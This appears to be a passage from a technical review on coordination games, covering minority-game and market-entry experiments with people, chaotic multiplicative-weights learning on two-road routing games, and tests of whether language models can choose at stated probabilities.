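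In the first simulations, volatility returned to the coin-toss level at very high temperatures. Challet and co-authors showed in *Comment on: Thermal model for Adaptive Competition in a Market* that this happened only because the runs were too short. Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues accepted the correction in *Reply to Comment on "Thermal Model for Adaptive Competition in a Market"*, but maintained that in the crowded phase the game performs better than the original at any finite temperature above about 1, if the players have enough time. The time needed grows with both the temperature and the number of players.

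### Players who allow for their own effect

Players in the original game score unused strategies as if using them would not have changed the vote, which makes those strategies look better than they are. Marsili and colleagues studied this mistake in a version where the payoff depends on the size of the majority. A player whose vote is a, either +1 or −1, receives −aA, where A is the net vote.

Suppose the other players' votes add up to +4 and the player chooses +1. The net vote is then +5, so the player loses 5. The player credits an unused strategy that called for −1 with a gain of 5. But if the player had chosen −1, the net vote would have been +3 and the gain only 3, so the player overrates the unused strategy by 2. There is no error if the unused strategy called for the same side as the strategy in use. Random strategies disagree half the time, so the average error is 1 per round.

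Marsili and colleagues corrected for this by adding a small reward, η, to the strategy the player has just used. With η = 1, the reward cancels the average error. The players then settle close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each keeps to one strategy, and adding players reduces volatility instead of increasing it.

A much smaller reward is enough in the crowded phase. Marsili and colleagues compared α ≈ 0.079 with α ≈ 0.63, which correspond to 101 players with m = 3 and m = 6. At 0.63, volatility changed gradually with η. At 0.079, it dropped abruptly as soon as η rose above zero, and they write that such drops can span several orders of magnitude. Without the reward, players keep moving between many combinations of strategies that look equally good to them, and a slight preference for keeping their current strategies stops this.

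One player's effect on the total is only about 1/N, but ignoring it matters even in a large population because all the players ignore it at once. Correcting for this effect also benefits the player who does it. If the other players' behaviour is statistically stable, the player's average payoff rises as η goes from 0 to 1. Beyond 1, the player may get stuck with a strategy that isn't its best.

The calculation assumes an infinitely large population and random histories, and simulations matched it well only for intermediate values of η. It also relies on the players having different tables. If players with identical tables and scores all rewarded the strategy they had just used, they would all keep using the same one.

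### Longer memories in a mixed population

Challet and Zhang tested a mixed population of 1,001 players, each with five strategies and a memory of 1 to 10 rounds. Players with longer memories won more on average, but the advantage levelled off at about six rounds. In another experiment, all players began with a memory of two rounds, and copies of the best player occasionally gained or lost one round of memory. The average memory grew and then levelled off, which Challet and Zhang compare to an arms race.

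These experiments didn't vary how many players had each memory length, so they can't show how the advantage of a longer memory depends on the number of players who have it. Simulations by Savit and colleagues offer some evidence. When all 101 players used four-round histories, those histories didn't help predict the winning side, but five-round histories did, so a single player with a five-round memory would have had a pattern to exploit. When all 101 players used five-round histories, those stopped being predictive too, so an extra round of memory probably helps only while few players have it.

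The population can still gain as the individual advantage disappears. With 101 players, volatility falls as everyone's memory grows from three rounds to six, so the group wins more points. Memory beyond six rounds makes coordination worse.

### Whether the history has to be real

In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna replaced the real history with random bits. In each round, all players received the same random history, looked it up in their tables and scored their strategies by which side actually won. With 101 players, the volatility curve was the same as in the original game. Cavagna concluded that memory is irrelevant and that m matters only because it sets the number of possible strategies.

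The invented history had to be the same for every player. When Cavagna gave each player a different history, they did no better or worse than players who chose by coin toss. A shared signal can therefore cause crowding or help players coordinate even if it contains no information about the game.

Challet and Marsili found that real and random histories give the same results only below the critical α. Above it, some real histories occur more often than others, so the players effectively face fewer of them, and volatility is lower than with random histories.

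In *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, Ho, Man and colleagues then found that real and random histories also produce different results in the crowded phase. They simulated up to 3,232 players and averaged 1,000 runs for each setting. For α below about 0.2, real histories produced higher volatility than random ones, and the gap widened as the population grew. They think earlier studies missed this because results varied too much between runs with 101 players. Hung and Liaw, in *Effective memory of the minority game*, also report a substantial difference in this phase.

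Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to a cycle of 2^(m+1) rounds. In the crowded phase with real histories, each history tends to appear twice per cycle, and a different side wins each time. At the end of the cycle, all strategies have nearly equal scores, so many players are again ready to switch strategies together. Random histories don't follow this cycle, so scores drift further apart and players keep their strategies for longer. Cavagna's claim was therefore too strong, but the main point about crowding holds because crowding also occurs with random histories.

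### Assumptions that reasoning agents would break

Players in the minority game can't invent a strategy or notice a pattern that isn't in their tables. The crowded phase has an obvious pattern, in which the winning side tends to alternate each time a given history returns. An agent that kept notes could choose the side that lost the last time the same history occurred. Hart and Johnson point out that persistence and anti-persistence are missing from the tables.

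One agent using this rule among ordinary players would win often. If all the agents used it, they would all choose the side that lost last time, and it would lose again. Each time a history recurred, they would crowd onto the same side as before, even though every agent had correctly identified a pattern in the earlier data.

A reasoning agent could also work out how its own choice would have changed the vote, which the original players never do. If agents could talk, they could use a contract described by Marsili and colleagues, in which two players toss a coin to decide who goes to which side, so their votes always cancel. Both players gain from this agreement and neither has a reason to break it. With 101 agents, 50 such pairs would leave one agent unpaired, and the sides would differ by one in every round.

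The original players differ because their strategies are drawn at random. Copies of one language model that write their own strategies from the same prompt may differ much less. If each copy chose by flipping its own fair coin, the volatility would be 1. That is better than ordinary players do with m = 3, but much worse than the 0.22 that players with different strategy tables and m = 6 can reach without communicating.

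## People in entry, minority and route-choice experiments

Players in the bar and minority-game simulations follow rules that researchers wrote or assigned to them. People in laboratory experiments use their own rules, and researchers use their results as a benchmark for AI agents. For instance, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had language-model agents repeat a routing experiment first run with people. In most of these games, the number of people choosing each option is close to the equilibrium number, but individuals settle into different habits, and few randomise as the theory predicts.

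### Market-entry games

In a market-entry game, each player decides whether to enter a market. Staying out pays a fixed amount, v, while entering pays v + r(C − m), where m is the number of entrants, C is the market's capacity and r is a positive constant. Each extra entrant therefore lowers every entrant's payoff by r, whereas at Arthur's bar the payoff for everyone there drops all at once when attendance passes a threshold. In every Nash equilibrium, the average number of entrants is between C − 1 and C.

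The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described the first such experiment in 1988. The number of entrants stayed close to capacity, which he said looked "like magic".

A simple form of learning may explain how people coordinate in market entry games. In *Coordination, "Magic," and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game*, Erev and Rapoport (1998) had groups of 12 play 20 rounds with a fixed capacity. Entry moved quickly towards equilibrium even when players knew only their own payoffs, and faster when they knew more. Reinforcement learning predicts this, because entrants become less likely to enter again when a crowded market pays less than staying out.

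In *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, Rapoport, Seale and colleagues (1998) varied the market's capacity over 100 rounds and announced it before each decision. Equilibrium theory described the total number of entrants extremely well, but players differed substantially from one another, and practice did not reduce the differences.

Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, suspected that earlier experiments had been too short, or had changed conditions too often, for players to settle down. They proved that reinforcement learners in entry games end up in a pure equilibrium, where some players always enter and the rest always stay out. Players who use a noisy form of fictitious play end up close to such an equilibrium. Whitehead later proved the same result for reinforcement learners in the El Farol bar problem.

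To test this, Duffy and Hopkins had groups of six play the same game for 100 rounds. Staying out paid $8. A lone entrant received $10.20, and each additional entrant reduced every entrant's payoff by $2, down to $0.20 if all six entered. Players received their earnings from four randomly chosen rounds. In the pure equilibria, two people enter. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player enters with probability 0.22, which gives an average of 1.32 entrants and a standard deviation of about 1.

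Three groups played under each of three conditions. With limited information, players saw only their own payoffs and didn't know they were playing with other people. With aggregate information, they knew the payoff rule and saw how many players had entered. With full information, they also saw what each numbered player had done.

Average entry ranged from 1.65 to 2.39 across the nine groups, and the standard deviation from 0.52 to 1.09. Of the three groups with full information, one reached a pure equilibrium in round 54 and another in round 85, and both stayed there until the end. The third held one for only seven rounds. None of the other six groups had settled into a pure equilibrium by the last ten rounds.

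Neither learning model predicts this effect, because neither uses information about who did what. One plausible explanation is that a player who sees the same two people enter every time has a good reason to stop trying to enter. Identifying players by number would then help break the symmetry, even though nobody has assigned turns.

### How fixed differences reduce the swings

The number of entrants can vary less when people have different habits than when they all toss coins, even if they ignore one another. If six people each enter independently with probability 0.5, the variance of the number of entrants is 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. If instead two always enter, two never do and two toss coins, the average is still 3, but the variance falls to 0.5 because only the coin-tossers contribute to it.

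In general, if player i enters independently with probability pᵢ, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities, then

Var(m) = Np̄(1−p̄) − Σ(pᵢ−p̄)²

The first term is the variance if everyone enters with the average probability. The second is the reduction that comes from people's differences.

In one of Duffy and Hopkins's groups with limited information, the six members did not know that the others existed. Over the 100 rounds, they entered 4%, 12%, 13%, 24%, 67% and 90% of the time, for an average of 2.1 entrants per round. The number of entrants had a standard deviation of 0.84. It would have been 1.17 if all six had entered independently 35% of the time, which gives the same average, and 0.87 if each had entered independently at their own actual rate. Differences in how often its members entered therefore account for nearly all of the group's advantage over identical randomisers.

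The formula is also accurate to within about 0.1 of the standard deviation for the other five groups that couldn't see who had entered. Entry in one of these groups varied at least as much as it would have with six identical randomisers with the same average. In the three groups with full information, the measured standard deviation was 0.1 to 0.23 lower than the formula gives, which suggests that their members also adjusted to one another.

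Habits keep the number of entrants steady but don't by themselves bring it near capacity. If five of the six people always entered, for example, there would be constant crowding. It took learning to bring the groups' average near capacity, and learning also helped create the habits.

### Choosing between two roads

A route-choice game has no safe option, because the travel time on every road depends on how many people use it. Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, had 12 groups of 18 students choose between a main road and a side road for 200 rounds. The travel times were

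main road: 6 + 2 × (number of users)
side road: 12 + 3 × (number of users)

A player's payoff was 40 minus the travel time, converted into money. With 12 people on the main road and 6 on the side road, the travel time is 30 on both and nobody gains by switching. In half the groups, players saw only the travel time on the road they had taken, while in the rest they saw the times on both roads.

The average number of players on the side road was 5.98 in the groups with less information and 6.06 in those with more. The number kept fluctuating to the end, with standard deviations between 1.53 and 1.94. Every group fluctuated less than in the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where the standard deviation would be 1.98, though some only slightly. The mixed equilibrium also predicts 72% more road changes than the players made.

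Seeing both travel times helped a little. The average standard deviation was 1.67, compared with 1.78 in the groups with less information, and about 4.3 people changed roads per round instead of 4.8. Selten and colleagues suggest that players who see only their own road's time sometimes switch just to find out about the other one.

People also reacted to the same experience in opposite ways. About 44% of those who ever changed roads were what Selten and colleagues call direct responders, who tended to switch after a bad trip. Another 14% were contrary responders, who tended to switch after a good trip because they expected others to crowd onto that road. The remaining 42% fitted neither description clearly. The two responses partly cancel out, because after a jam on the main road, direct responders leave it while contrary responders on the side road move onto it. Four of the 216 players never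 left the main road.

In every group, players who changed roads more often tended to earn less. Switching may have lowered their earnings, or players who were doing badly may have had more reason to experiment. Either way, the pattern gives little sign that players could profit from predicting what others would do.

Selten and colleagues then used a simulation to test whether such differences could arise among players who start out the same. Each simulated player could take the main road, take the side road, respond directly or respond contrarily, and became more likely to repeat options that had earned high payoffs. All 18 began with the same preferences, but their own random choices made them diverge, as with Whitehead's customers, and many came to rely mainly on one option. The simulated standard deviation was 1.65, within the human range. This is only weak evidence that people learn this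 way, because the researchers tried 12,100 sets of starting preferences to find one that matched all six of their measures.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found that twelve groups of 20 people also stayed close to an even split between two identical roads.

### Minority games in the laboratory

People have less reason to stick with one choice in a minority game than Selten's commuters do, who all earn the same in equilibrium. The majority in a minority game earns nothing, so a player on the losing side loses nothing by switching alone.

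*A laboratory experiment on the minority game* (Bottazzi and Devetag, 2003) found remarkably good coordination in groups of five who stayed together for 100 rounds. The researchers varied how many past results players could see and how much they knew about each other's choices. The extra information about others brought no significant gain. Their later paper, *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games* (Bottazzi and Devetag, 2007), found that players' choices were more closely related to their own past choices than to past results.

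Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner (2011), in *The Minority Game Unpacked*, recorded people's reasoning by using teams of three students as players. Three teams played each other for 100 rounds, and the winning team earned €0.75. Some teams saw only which side had won, while others saw every team's choice. Most groups improved with time, but only 0.6% of the suggestions about what to do were to randomise. The teams mostly discussed what the others had done or might do next, and how their own past choices had turned out. Only about 4% of their arguments concerned what other teams believed, but teams that made such arguments tended to earn more.

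In *The Minority of Three-Game*, Chmura, Güth and colleagues (2010) gave 108 students a device that randomised for them, because people might fail to randomise simply because they are bad at it. The students played in groups of three for 50 rounds, with new opponents each round. In each round, every player decided how many of the 100 balls in a virtual urn to mark X and how many Y, and the computer drew one ball to determine that player's choice. A player whose choice differed from the other two earned €1. All three players then saw each other's choices and payoffs.

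On average the urns held 49 X balls, almost exactly what equilibrium theory predicts, but this average came from a mixture of players who mostly weren't using the equilibrium strategy. Tossing a fair coin best described only 24% of them. Reinforcement learning best described 29%, more than any other rule. One player put in 50 X balls every time, while another alternated between 100 and none.

In *Strategies and evolution in the minority game* (Linde, Sonnemans and Tuinstra, 2014), students wrote their strategies as programs for a five-player game. Each program could use the last five rounds to set its probability of switching sides. Each week for five weeks, the researchers ran every possible combination of five programs for 100 rounds and gave prizes to the five students whose programs did best. About three-quarters of the programs used randomisation, so people do randomise when the task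 encourages it. The students didn't get noticeably better at coordinating, even though they could test new programs against the previous week's entries.

The results of these four experiments compare with coin tosses as follows:

| Who played | Same group throughout? | Average winners per round | With fair coins | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | Yes | About 1.56 or more | 1.56 | 2 |
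| Three teams | Yes | Above 0.75 in 10 of 12 groups | 0.75 | 1 |
| Three people | No | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Five programs | No | 1.56 to 1.61 | 1.56 | 2 |

The groups that stayed together tended to do better than random choice, while the reshuffled ones roughly matched it. One likely reason is that a habit helps only if it fits the habits of the other players. Someone who always chooses X does well with two people who usually choose Y, but after a reshuffle may be grouped with two more X players. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't establish whether reshuffling caused the difference.

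Linde and colleagues also ran the students' programs in an evolutionary simulation, in which successful programs spread. Four fairly simple programs survived, and coordination improved substantially. Surprisingly, the survivors had not done especially well in the original contest; a program's success depended on which others it faced.

### Poor results and small groups

Players can do poorly even when total entry is near equilibrium. In all nine of Duffy and Hopkins's groups, players averaged less than the $8 per round they could have earned by never entering. In the last ten rounds, one group with aggregate information averaged three entrants in a market where only two could profit, and its average payoff fell to $6.70.

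Devetag and colleagues describe work by Rami Zwick and Amnon Rapoport in which even total entry failed to approach equilibrium when payoffs were nonlinear and mistakes were penalized much more heavily. The payoff in the bar problem also drops suddenly at capacity, so Kahneman's "magic" may not apply there. Devetag and colleagues also cite experiments in which players had trouble reaching a pure equilibrium when choosing among several markets.

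Most of these players were students, who played for modest sums in sessions of an hour or two. Other populations may behave differently. Chmura and colleagues mention an experiment by Chmura and Pitz in which Chinese participants repeated their choices more often than German participants did. Duffy and Hopkins had only three groups in each condition, so one unusual group could change the overall result.

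Weak correlations between people's choices are also easy to miss in small groups. An average pairwise correlation of 0.01 raises the variance by 17% among 18 commuters, which would be hard to detect in a few sessions, but makes it about 100 times as large among 10,000. So even if Selten's students come close to balance, a city of drivers who follow the same traffic reports might not.

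## Learning algorithms choosing between two roads

Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every congestion game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. His method also shows that players reach one if they revise their choices one at a time. Learning algorithms often revise all at once, and traffic in the same game can then swing between two roads forever as each driver tries to avoid delay.

### Revising one at a time

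Rosenthal's method relies on a potential function, a number Φ that falls whenever a single player makes an improvement. To calculate it, imagine the drivers joining each road one after another, and add up the travel time each would face on joining. A road with n drivers contributes

c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n)

where c(j) is its travel time with j drivers. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, use the same function. When one driver changes roads, Φ loses the last term of the old road and gains a new last term for the new one. The difference is exactly the change in that driver's own travel time. Every switch that saves a driver time therefore lowers Φ by the same amount. Since the drivers can only be arranged in finitely many ways, the switching must stop, and it stops at an equilibrium.

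Suppose all 18 of Selten's commuters start on the main road, where the trip takes 42, and switch one at a time. The first to switch needs only 15 on the side road. The sixth still gains, going from 32 to 30, but a seventh would go from 30 to 33, so the switching ends with 12 drivers on the main road and 6 on the side road. Φ has then fallen from 450 to 363. If all 18 had switched at once, the side road would have taken 66 and Φ would have risen to 729. The main road would then be empty, so they would all switch back in the next round.

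### Revising all at once

Real learning algorithms react less abruptly than this. Under the multiplicative weights update, a standard algorithm in machine learning and game theory, each driver has a probability of taking each road. After every round, the driver multiplies each probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's travel time, then rescales the two so they add to 1. The learning rate ε lies between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1 and travel times of 3 and 5, a driver who started at 50:50 moves to about 55:45. The driver has to know the travel time even on the road not taken.

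Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, studied a very large population of N drivers who all use this algorithm. If all have the same probability x of taking road one, x is also that road's share of the traffic. Let the travel times be k₁Nx on road one and k₂N(1−x) on road two. The new share is

x' = x(1−ε)^(k₁Nx) / [x(1−ε)^(k₁Nx) + (1−x)(1−ε)^(k₂N(1−x))]

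Dividing the top and bottom by (1−ε)^(k₁Nx) leaves a single power, whose exponent is k₂N − (k₁+k₂)Nx. The travel times are equal when x = k₂/(k₁+k₂), so this is the equilibrium share, b. Writing the power as an exponential gives

x' = x / (x + (1−x) exp(a(x−b))), where a = (k₁+k₂) N ln(1/(1−ε))

For small learning rates, a is close to (k₁+k₂)Nε. Doubling the number of drivers therefore has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Either way, drivers react more strongly to a given imbalance.

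The formula is easier to use with odds. Each round multiplies the odds of taking road one, x/(1−x), by exp(−a(x−b)), so the odds fall when road one has more than its equilibrium share and rise when it has less.

### When the equilibrium is stable

Suppose x is above b by a small distance d. The logarithm of the odds then falls by ad. Near b, a change in x changes the log odds by 1/(b(1−b)) times as much, so x falls by ab(1−b)d. The new distance from equilibrium is

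d' = [1 − ab(1−b)] d

If ab(1−b) is below 1, the share approaches its equilibrium, b, from one side. If it is between 1 and 2, the share overshoots b, but by less each time. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last, so the equilibrium is stable only when ab(1−b) < 2. For two equal roads, where b = 0.5, this means a must be below 8.

Start with 60% of the traffic on road one, which makes the odds 1.5. With a = 4, the first round multiplies them by exp(−0.4) = 0.670 and gives a share of 0.501. With a = 10, it multiplies them by exp(−1) = 0.368 and gives 0.356. Further rounds go as follows:

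| Round | Share on road one, a = 4 | Share on road one, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.356 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.810 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.161 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.851 |
| 7 | 0.500 | 0.146 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.855 |

In the second population, the share of drivers on each road ends up alternating between about 14.5% and 85.5%, so at least 71% of drivers change roads every round, compared with about a quarter of Selten's commuters.

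The a = 10 column also describes a two-player game analysed by Palaiopanos and colleagues. They proved that if both players start with the same probability, almost every starting value leads to this cycle. Two players need an extreme learning rate to behave this way, about 0.99995 with costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. But if k₁+k₂ = 1, as in the rest of this section, 10,000 drivers reach a = 10 with a learning rate of only 0.001. Chotibut and colleagues proved that on equal roads a two-round cycle attracts almost all starting shares whenever a is above 8.

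### The right average at a higher cost

The problem doesn't show up in average use of the roads. Chotibut and colleagues prove that the average use of each road converges to its equilibrium share, however large the swings. Each round changes the log odds by −a(x−b), so the total change after T rounds is −a times the sum of the deviations x−b. The share never gets arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, so the log odds stay within fixed limits, and so does the sum. The average deviation is that sum divided by T, so it goes to zero as T grows.

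Travel times do not average out in the same way, because most drivers are on the crowded road when it is crowded. With k₁ = 1−b and k₂ = b, the total travel time of all drivers, divided by N², is

(1−b)x² + b(1−x)² = b(1−b) + (x−b)²

The first term is the minimum cost, which the population reaches at equilibrium. The long-run average cost relative to that minimum is therefore 1 + Var(x)/(b(1−b)). This ratio is about 1.50 for the cycle at a = 10 and about 1.97 at a = 20. On equal roads its maximum is 2, which occurs when everyone moves from one road to the other together.

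Researchers usually judge congestion games by their price of anarchy, the total travel time in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. It is exactly 1 in this game, and at most 4/3 in any large-population game whose travel times rise linearly with traffic. The cycle at a = 10 exceeds the 4/3 bound, which covers only equilibria and learners whose average regret per round shrinks to zero. A player's regret is their total travel time minus the total for the best single road over the same rounds. With a fixed learning rate, the average regret per round is N × Var(x), which stays positive as long as the swings continue.

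A driver who always took road one would average the equilibrium travel time. At a = 10, the learners therefore travel 50% longer than someone who ignores all the information and always takes the same road.

The losses are larger when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. If travel time grows with the p-th power of traffic, crowding everyone onto one of two equal roads multiplies it by 2^p compared with an even split. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove that common learning algorithms can raise average travel time by this factor, while the price of anarchy grows only in proportion to p/ln p.

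### Chaos on unequal roads

If the roads differ, the swings are lopsided. Suppose road one carries 75% of the traffic at equilibrium. Its share can then rise at most 25 points above equilibrium but fall as many as 75 points below. After one nearly empty round, road one becomes so attractive that drivers can take several crowded rounds to leave it again. The number of rounds between swings can vary, which allows much more complicated patterns than simple alternation.

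Chotibut and colleagues found that for b = 0.7, the equilibrium becomes unstable at about a = 9.5 and a two-round cycle replaces it. As a increases further, a four-round cycle follows, then longer ones and eventually chaos. They proved that for every b other than 0.5, a large enough a produces a three-round cycle. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke had proved that a system of this kind with a three-round cycle has cycles of every length and is chaotic.

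Li and Yorke's definition of chaos requires an uncountable set of starting shares in which the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then move apart again. The number of distinguishable traffic histories in this game also grows exponentially with their length, which is another common criterion for chaos.

With three or more roads, chaos can occur even if all the roads are identical. If drivers always split evenly between two of three identical roads, those two work like one larroad, so the game becomes one with two unequal roads. This proof covers only starting shares that keep the split even.

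Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) found similar behaviour in a wider family of algorithms, in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*. Each driver chooses probabilities that minimise ε times the total cost so far plus a penalty for extreme probabilities. One choice of penalty gives multiplicative weights. For a broad class of penalties, they proved that unequal roads lead to chaos once the population is large enough, and that average use still equals the equilibrium share.

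### Sensitivity to the start and to the learning rate

In their second example, Palaiopanos and colleagues proved chaos for a = 24 and b = 0.75. Iterating the map from two nearly identical starting shares shows how the paths can separate:

| Round | Start at 0.600 | Start at 0.601 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.601 |
| 5 | 0.582 | 0.588 |
| 10 | 0.435 | 0.492 |
| 12 | 0.789 | 0.552 |
| 14 | 0.984 | 0.296 |

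In a city of 10,000 drivers, the two cases initially differ by ten drivers. After 14 rounds, nearly everyone is on road one in the first case, compared with fewer than a third of drivers in the second.

Not every starting share has to be this sensitive. The set in Li and Yorke's definition can be so thin that a random start almost never falls in it, and nearly all paths may then end in an ordinary cycle. In *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026), Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues therefore say only that a Li–Yorke chaotic system might be highly sensitive to its starting point. They also show how to calculate long-run averages of cost and regret even when individual paths are unpredictable, so a planner could know the average delay but not which road will be jammed next month.

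Even these averages can depend on the starting share. For b = 0.61, Chotibut and colleagues found two stable cycles with different costs at the same value of a, and the starting share determined which one the drivers reached. With a different penalty, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) found both a stable equilibrium and chaos in the same game. The system would return to equilibrium after a small test disturbance, but a larger one could start permanent swings.

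Small differences in the learning rate matter most near the stability limit. On equal roads, raising a from 8 to 9 takes the population from equilibrium to a cycle between about 22% and 78%, with an average cost 30% above the minimum. Raising it from 3 to 4 does not change the long-run outcome. On unequal roads, small changes can also matter well above the limit. In the 2021 study, a mild change in a parameter replaced one chaotic pattern with a completely different one.

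### Drivers who learn at different speeds

Most of these proofs assume that every driver has the same learning rate. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) made this assumption when it proved that average use converges to equilibrium for a wide class of algorithms, and it left different rates as an open question. Chotibut and colleagues partly answered that question for multiplicative weights by proving that when two groups learn at different speeds, the population's average use of each road still converges to its equilibrium share. Their evidence for complicated patterns in such populations comes from simulations, for example with a = 10 for one group, a = 30 for the other and b = 0.7. According to *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026), later work has also found complex behaviour with unequal rates. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent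 learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) reports that letting the rates vary over time doesn't reliably eliminate complex behaviour either.

The two-group equations give a simple stability condition near equilibrium. Let pᵢ be driver i's probability of taking road one at equilibrium, and let aᵢ be the value a would have if everyone learned at driver i's rate. The equilibrium is stable when the average of aᵢpᵢ(1−pᵢ) over all drivers is below 2.

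Slow learners can therefore stabilize fast ones. If half the drivers have a = 4, the other half have a = 10, and all of them split their trips evenly, the average is 1.75 and the equilibrium is stable. If the fast half has a = 14 instead, the average is 2.25, and the slow half swings along with the fast half.

Different habits can stabilize the equilibrium even if everyone learns at the same rate. Suppose a = 10 for all drivers, but half take road one 80% of the time and half 20%. The average falls from 2.5 to 1.6, which makes the equilibrium stable. The fixed differences between people in the market-entry experiments reduced variance in the same way. Multiplicative weights preserves such differences, because drivers with equal learning rates all change their log odds by the same amount each round. Identical copies that start with the same probability don't have these differences.

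Fast learners gain while traffic moves steadily towards equilibrium, because they leave the crowded road first, but they lose when traffic cycles between the roads, because their probabilities of choosing each road swing furthest in step with the crowd. For example, if half the drivers on two equal roads have a = 6 and half have a = 14, the slow learners' travel times are about 26% longer than at equilibrium and the fast learners' are about 48% longer.

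*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) reports simulations in which fast learners had an advantage. The 200 agents used Q-learning, in which each agent keeps an estimate of how good each route is and moves that estimate partway towards its latest experience of the route. The agents usually took the route with the best estimate and explored less over time. Half the agents started from one place and half from another, and one group learned up to five times as fast as the other.

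On a small network with a new free link, the faster group had shorter travel times throughout the 10,000 steps, but the population's total travel time was about the same as with equal rates. On a simplified Amsterdam metro, populations with unequal rates reached equilibrium on both the pre-2018 and current networks, though the most unequal took thousands of steps. When Michailidis and colleagues added a hypothetical line, some populations never reached equilibrium.

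These agents learned from their own trips, on networks where the total cost mostly settled down, so the results don't conflict with the finding that fast learners lose when traffic cycles between two roads. They also show that a low total cost can hide a lasting disadvantage for one group.

### Smaller steps and their price

A small enough learning rate ε restores convergence. On two equal roads, the product a = Nε has to stay below about 8, so 10,000 drivers need a rate under about 0.0008 and a million need one under about 0.000008. The population with a = 4 reached equilibrium within two rounds, so convergence can still be fast. But the right rate depends on the number of drivers. A rate of 0.0004 gives a = 4 with 10,000 drivers but only a = 0.04 with 100, who then close just 1% of the remaining gap to equilibrium each round and need about 230 rounds to close nine-tenths of it.

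Piliouras and colleagues make a similar objection to the standard convergence guarantees. These guarantees assume a learning rate scaled down by the worst congestion the network could have, which makes agents nearly unresponsive to the delays they experience.

Drivers who don't know the size of the population can reduce their learning rate over time, for instance to 1/√n in round n. On two equal roads, the equilibrium then becomes stable after about N²/64 rounds. That is 156 rounds for 100 drivers but about 1.6 million for 10,000. At one choice a day, 1.6 million rounds would take commuters more than 4,000 years, while programs that choose once a second would finish in 18 days. Chotibut and colleagues add that if the population keeps growing in proportion to √n, the swings can continue forever.

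They also argue that scaling all costs to lie between 0 and 1 only hides the delay, because the unit then becomes the worst possible traffic jam. The delay grows with the number of roads. With two equal roads, the standard bound guarantees an average regret of at most 10% of the equilibrium travel time after about 1,100 rounds. With 100 equal roads, the worst jam is 100 times the equilibrium travel time, and the same guarantee takes about 18 million rounds. These figures are upper limits, and drivers may do better. However, Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations in which 20 devices choosing among three wireless networks failed to settle with multiplicative weights and did worse than with simple greedy choice.

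Palaiopanos and colleagues studied a slightly different formula, which multiplies each probability by 1 − ε × cost instead of (1−ε)^cost. They proved that under mild conditions it converges to equilibrium in congestion games, even if the players have different learning rates. In their two-player game with equal roads, where the usual formula cycles, it brings the players almost exactly to 50:50 in one round. But the multiplier must stay positive, so the learning rate ε must be below one divided by the largest possible cost. In a large population, this again forces the rate to be small.

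Strong reactions can also be stable if drivers don't all react at once. If each driver independently revises with probability q in each round, the stability condition near equilibrium becomes q × ab(1−b) < 2. With a = 10 on equal roads, revising in 40% of rounds has the same effect near equilibrium as lowering a to 4.

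## Language models asked to randomise or to differ from a copy

In the routing models, each driver chooses a road at random, with an exact probability for each road. Sampling also makes a language model's replies vary, but its decisions may not follow the probabilities an equilibrium requires. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested whether models can choose with a given probability, and whether copies of one model can choose differently when they are rewarded only for differing. Most models did badly at both without outside help.

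### Choosing with a stated probability

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six models a task with no opponent and no prizes. The prompt offered two letters and told the model, for example, to choose J with probability 1/3 and F with probability 2/3. Foster tried nine probabilities, from 1% to 99%, and varied the letters and their order. Each decision took place in a new conversation, so the replies to one prompt show what a population of copies would do.

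Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The other three models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are commercial. The table gives the percentage of replies that chose the letter to which the prompt assigned the stated probability. In all of these runs, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Told 33% | Told 50% | Told 67% | Told 33%, with random-number tool | Told 50%, with tool | Told 67%, with tool |
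|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 63 | 100 | 40 | 50 | 65 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 84 | 100 | 37 | 43 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 51 | 100 | 38 | 53 | 66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 70 | 100 | 31 | 49 | 66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0 | 77 | 100 | 37 | 50 | 66 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 4 | 90 | 99 | 32 | 47 | 67 |

Without the tool, the models almost always chose the more likely letter. Four of the six never chose the less likely letter when the probabilities were unequal. A developer who tells 100 copies to go to the bar with probability 0.6 should therefore expect nearly all of them to go, even though going with probability 0.6 is the correct equilibrium strategy.

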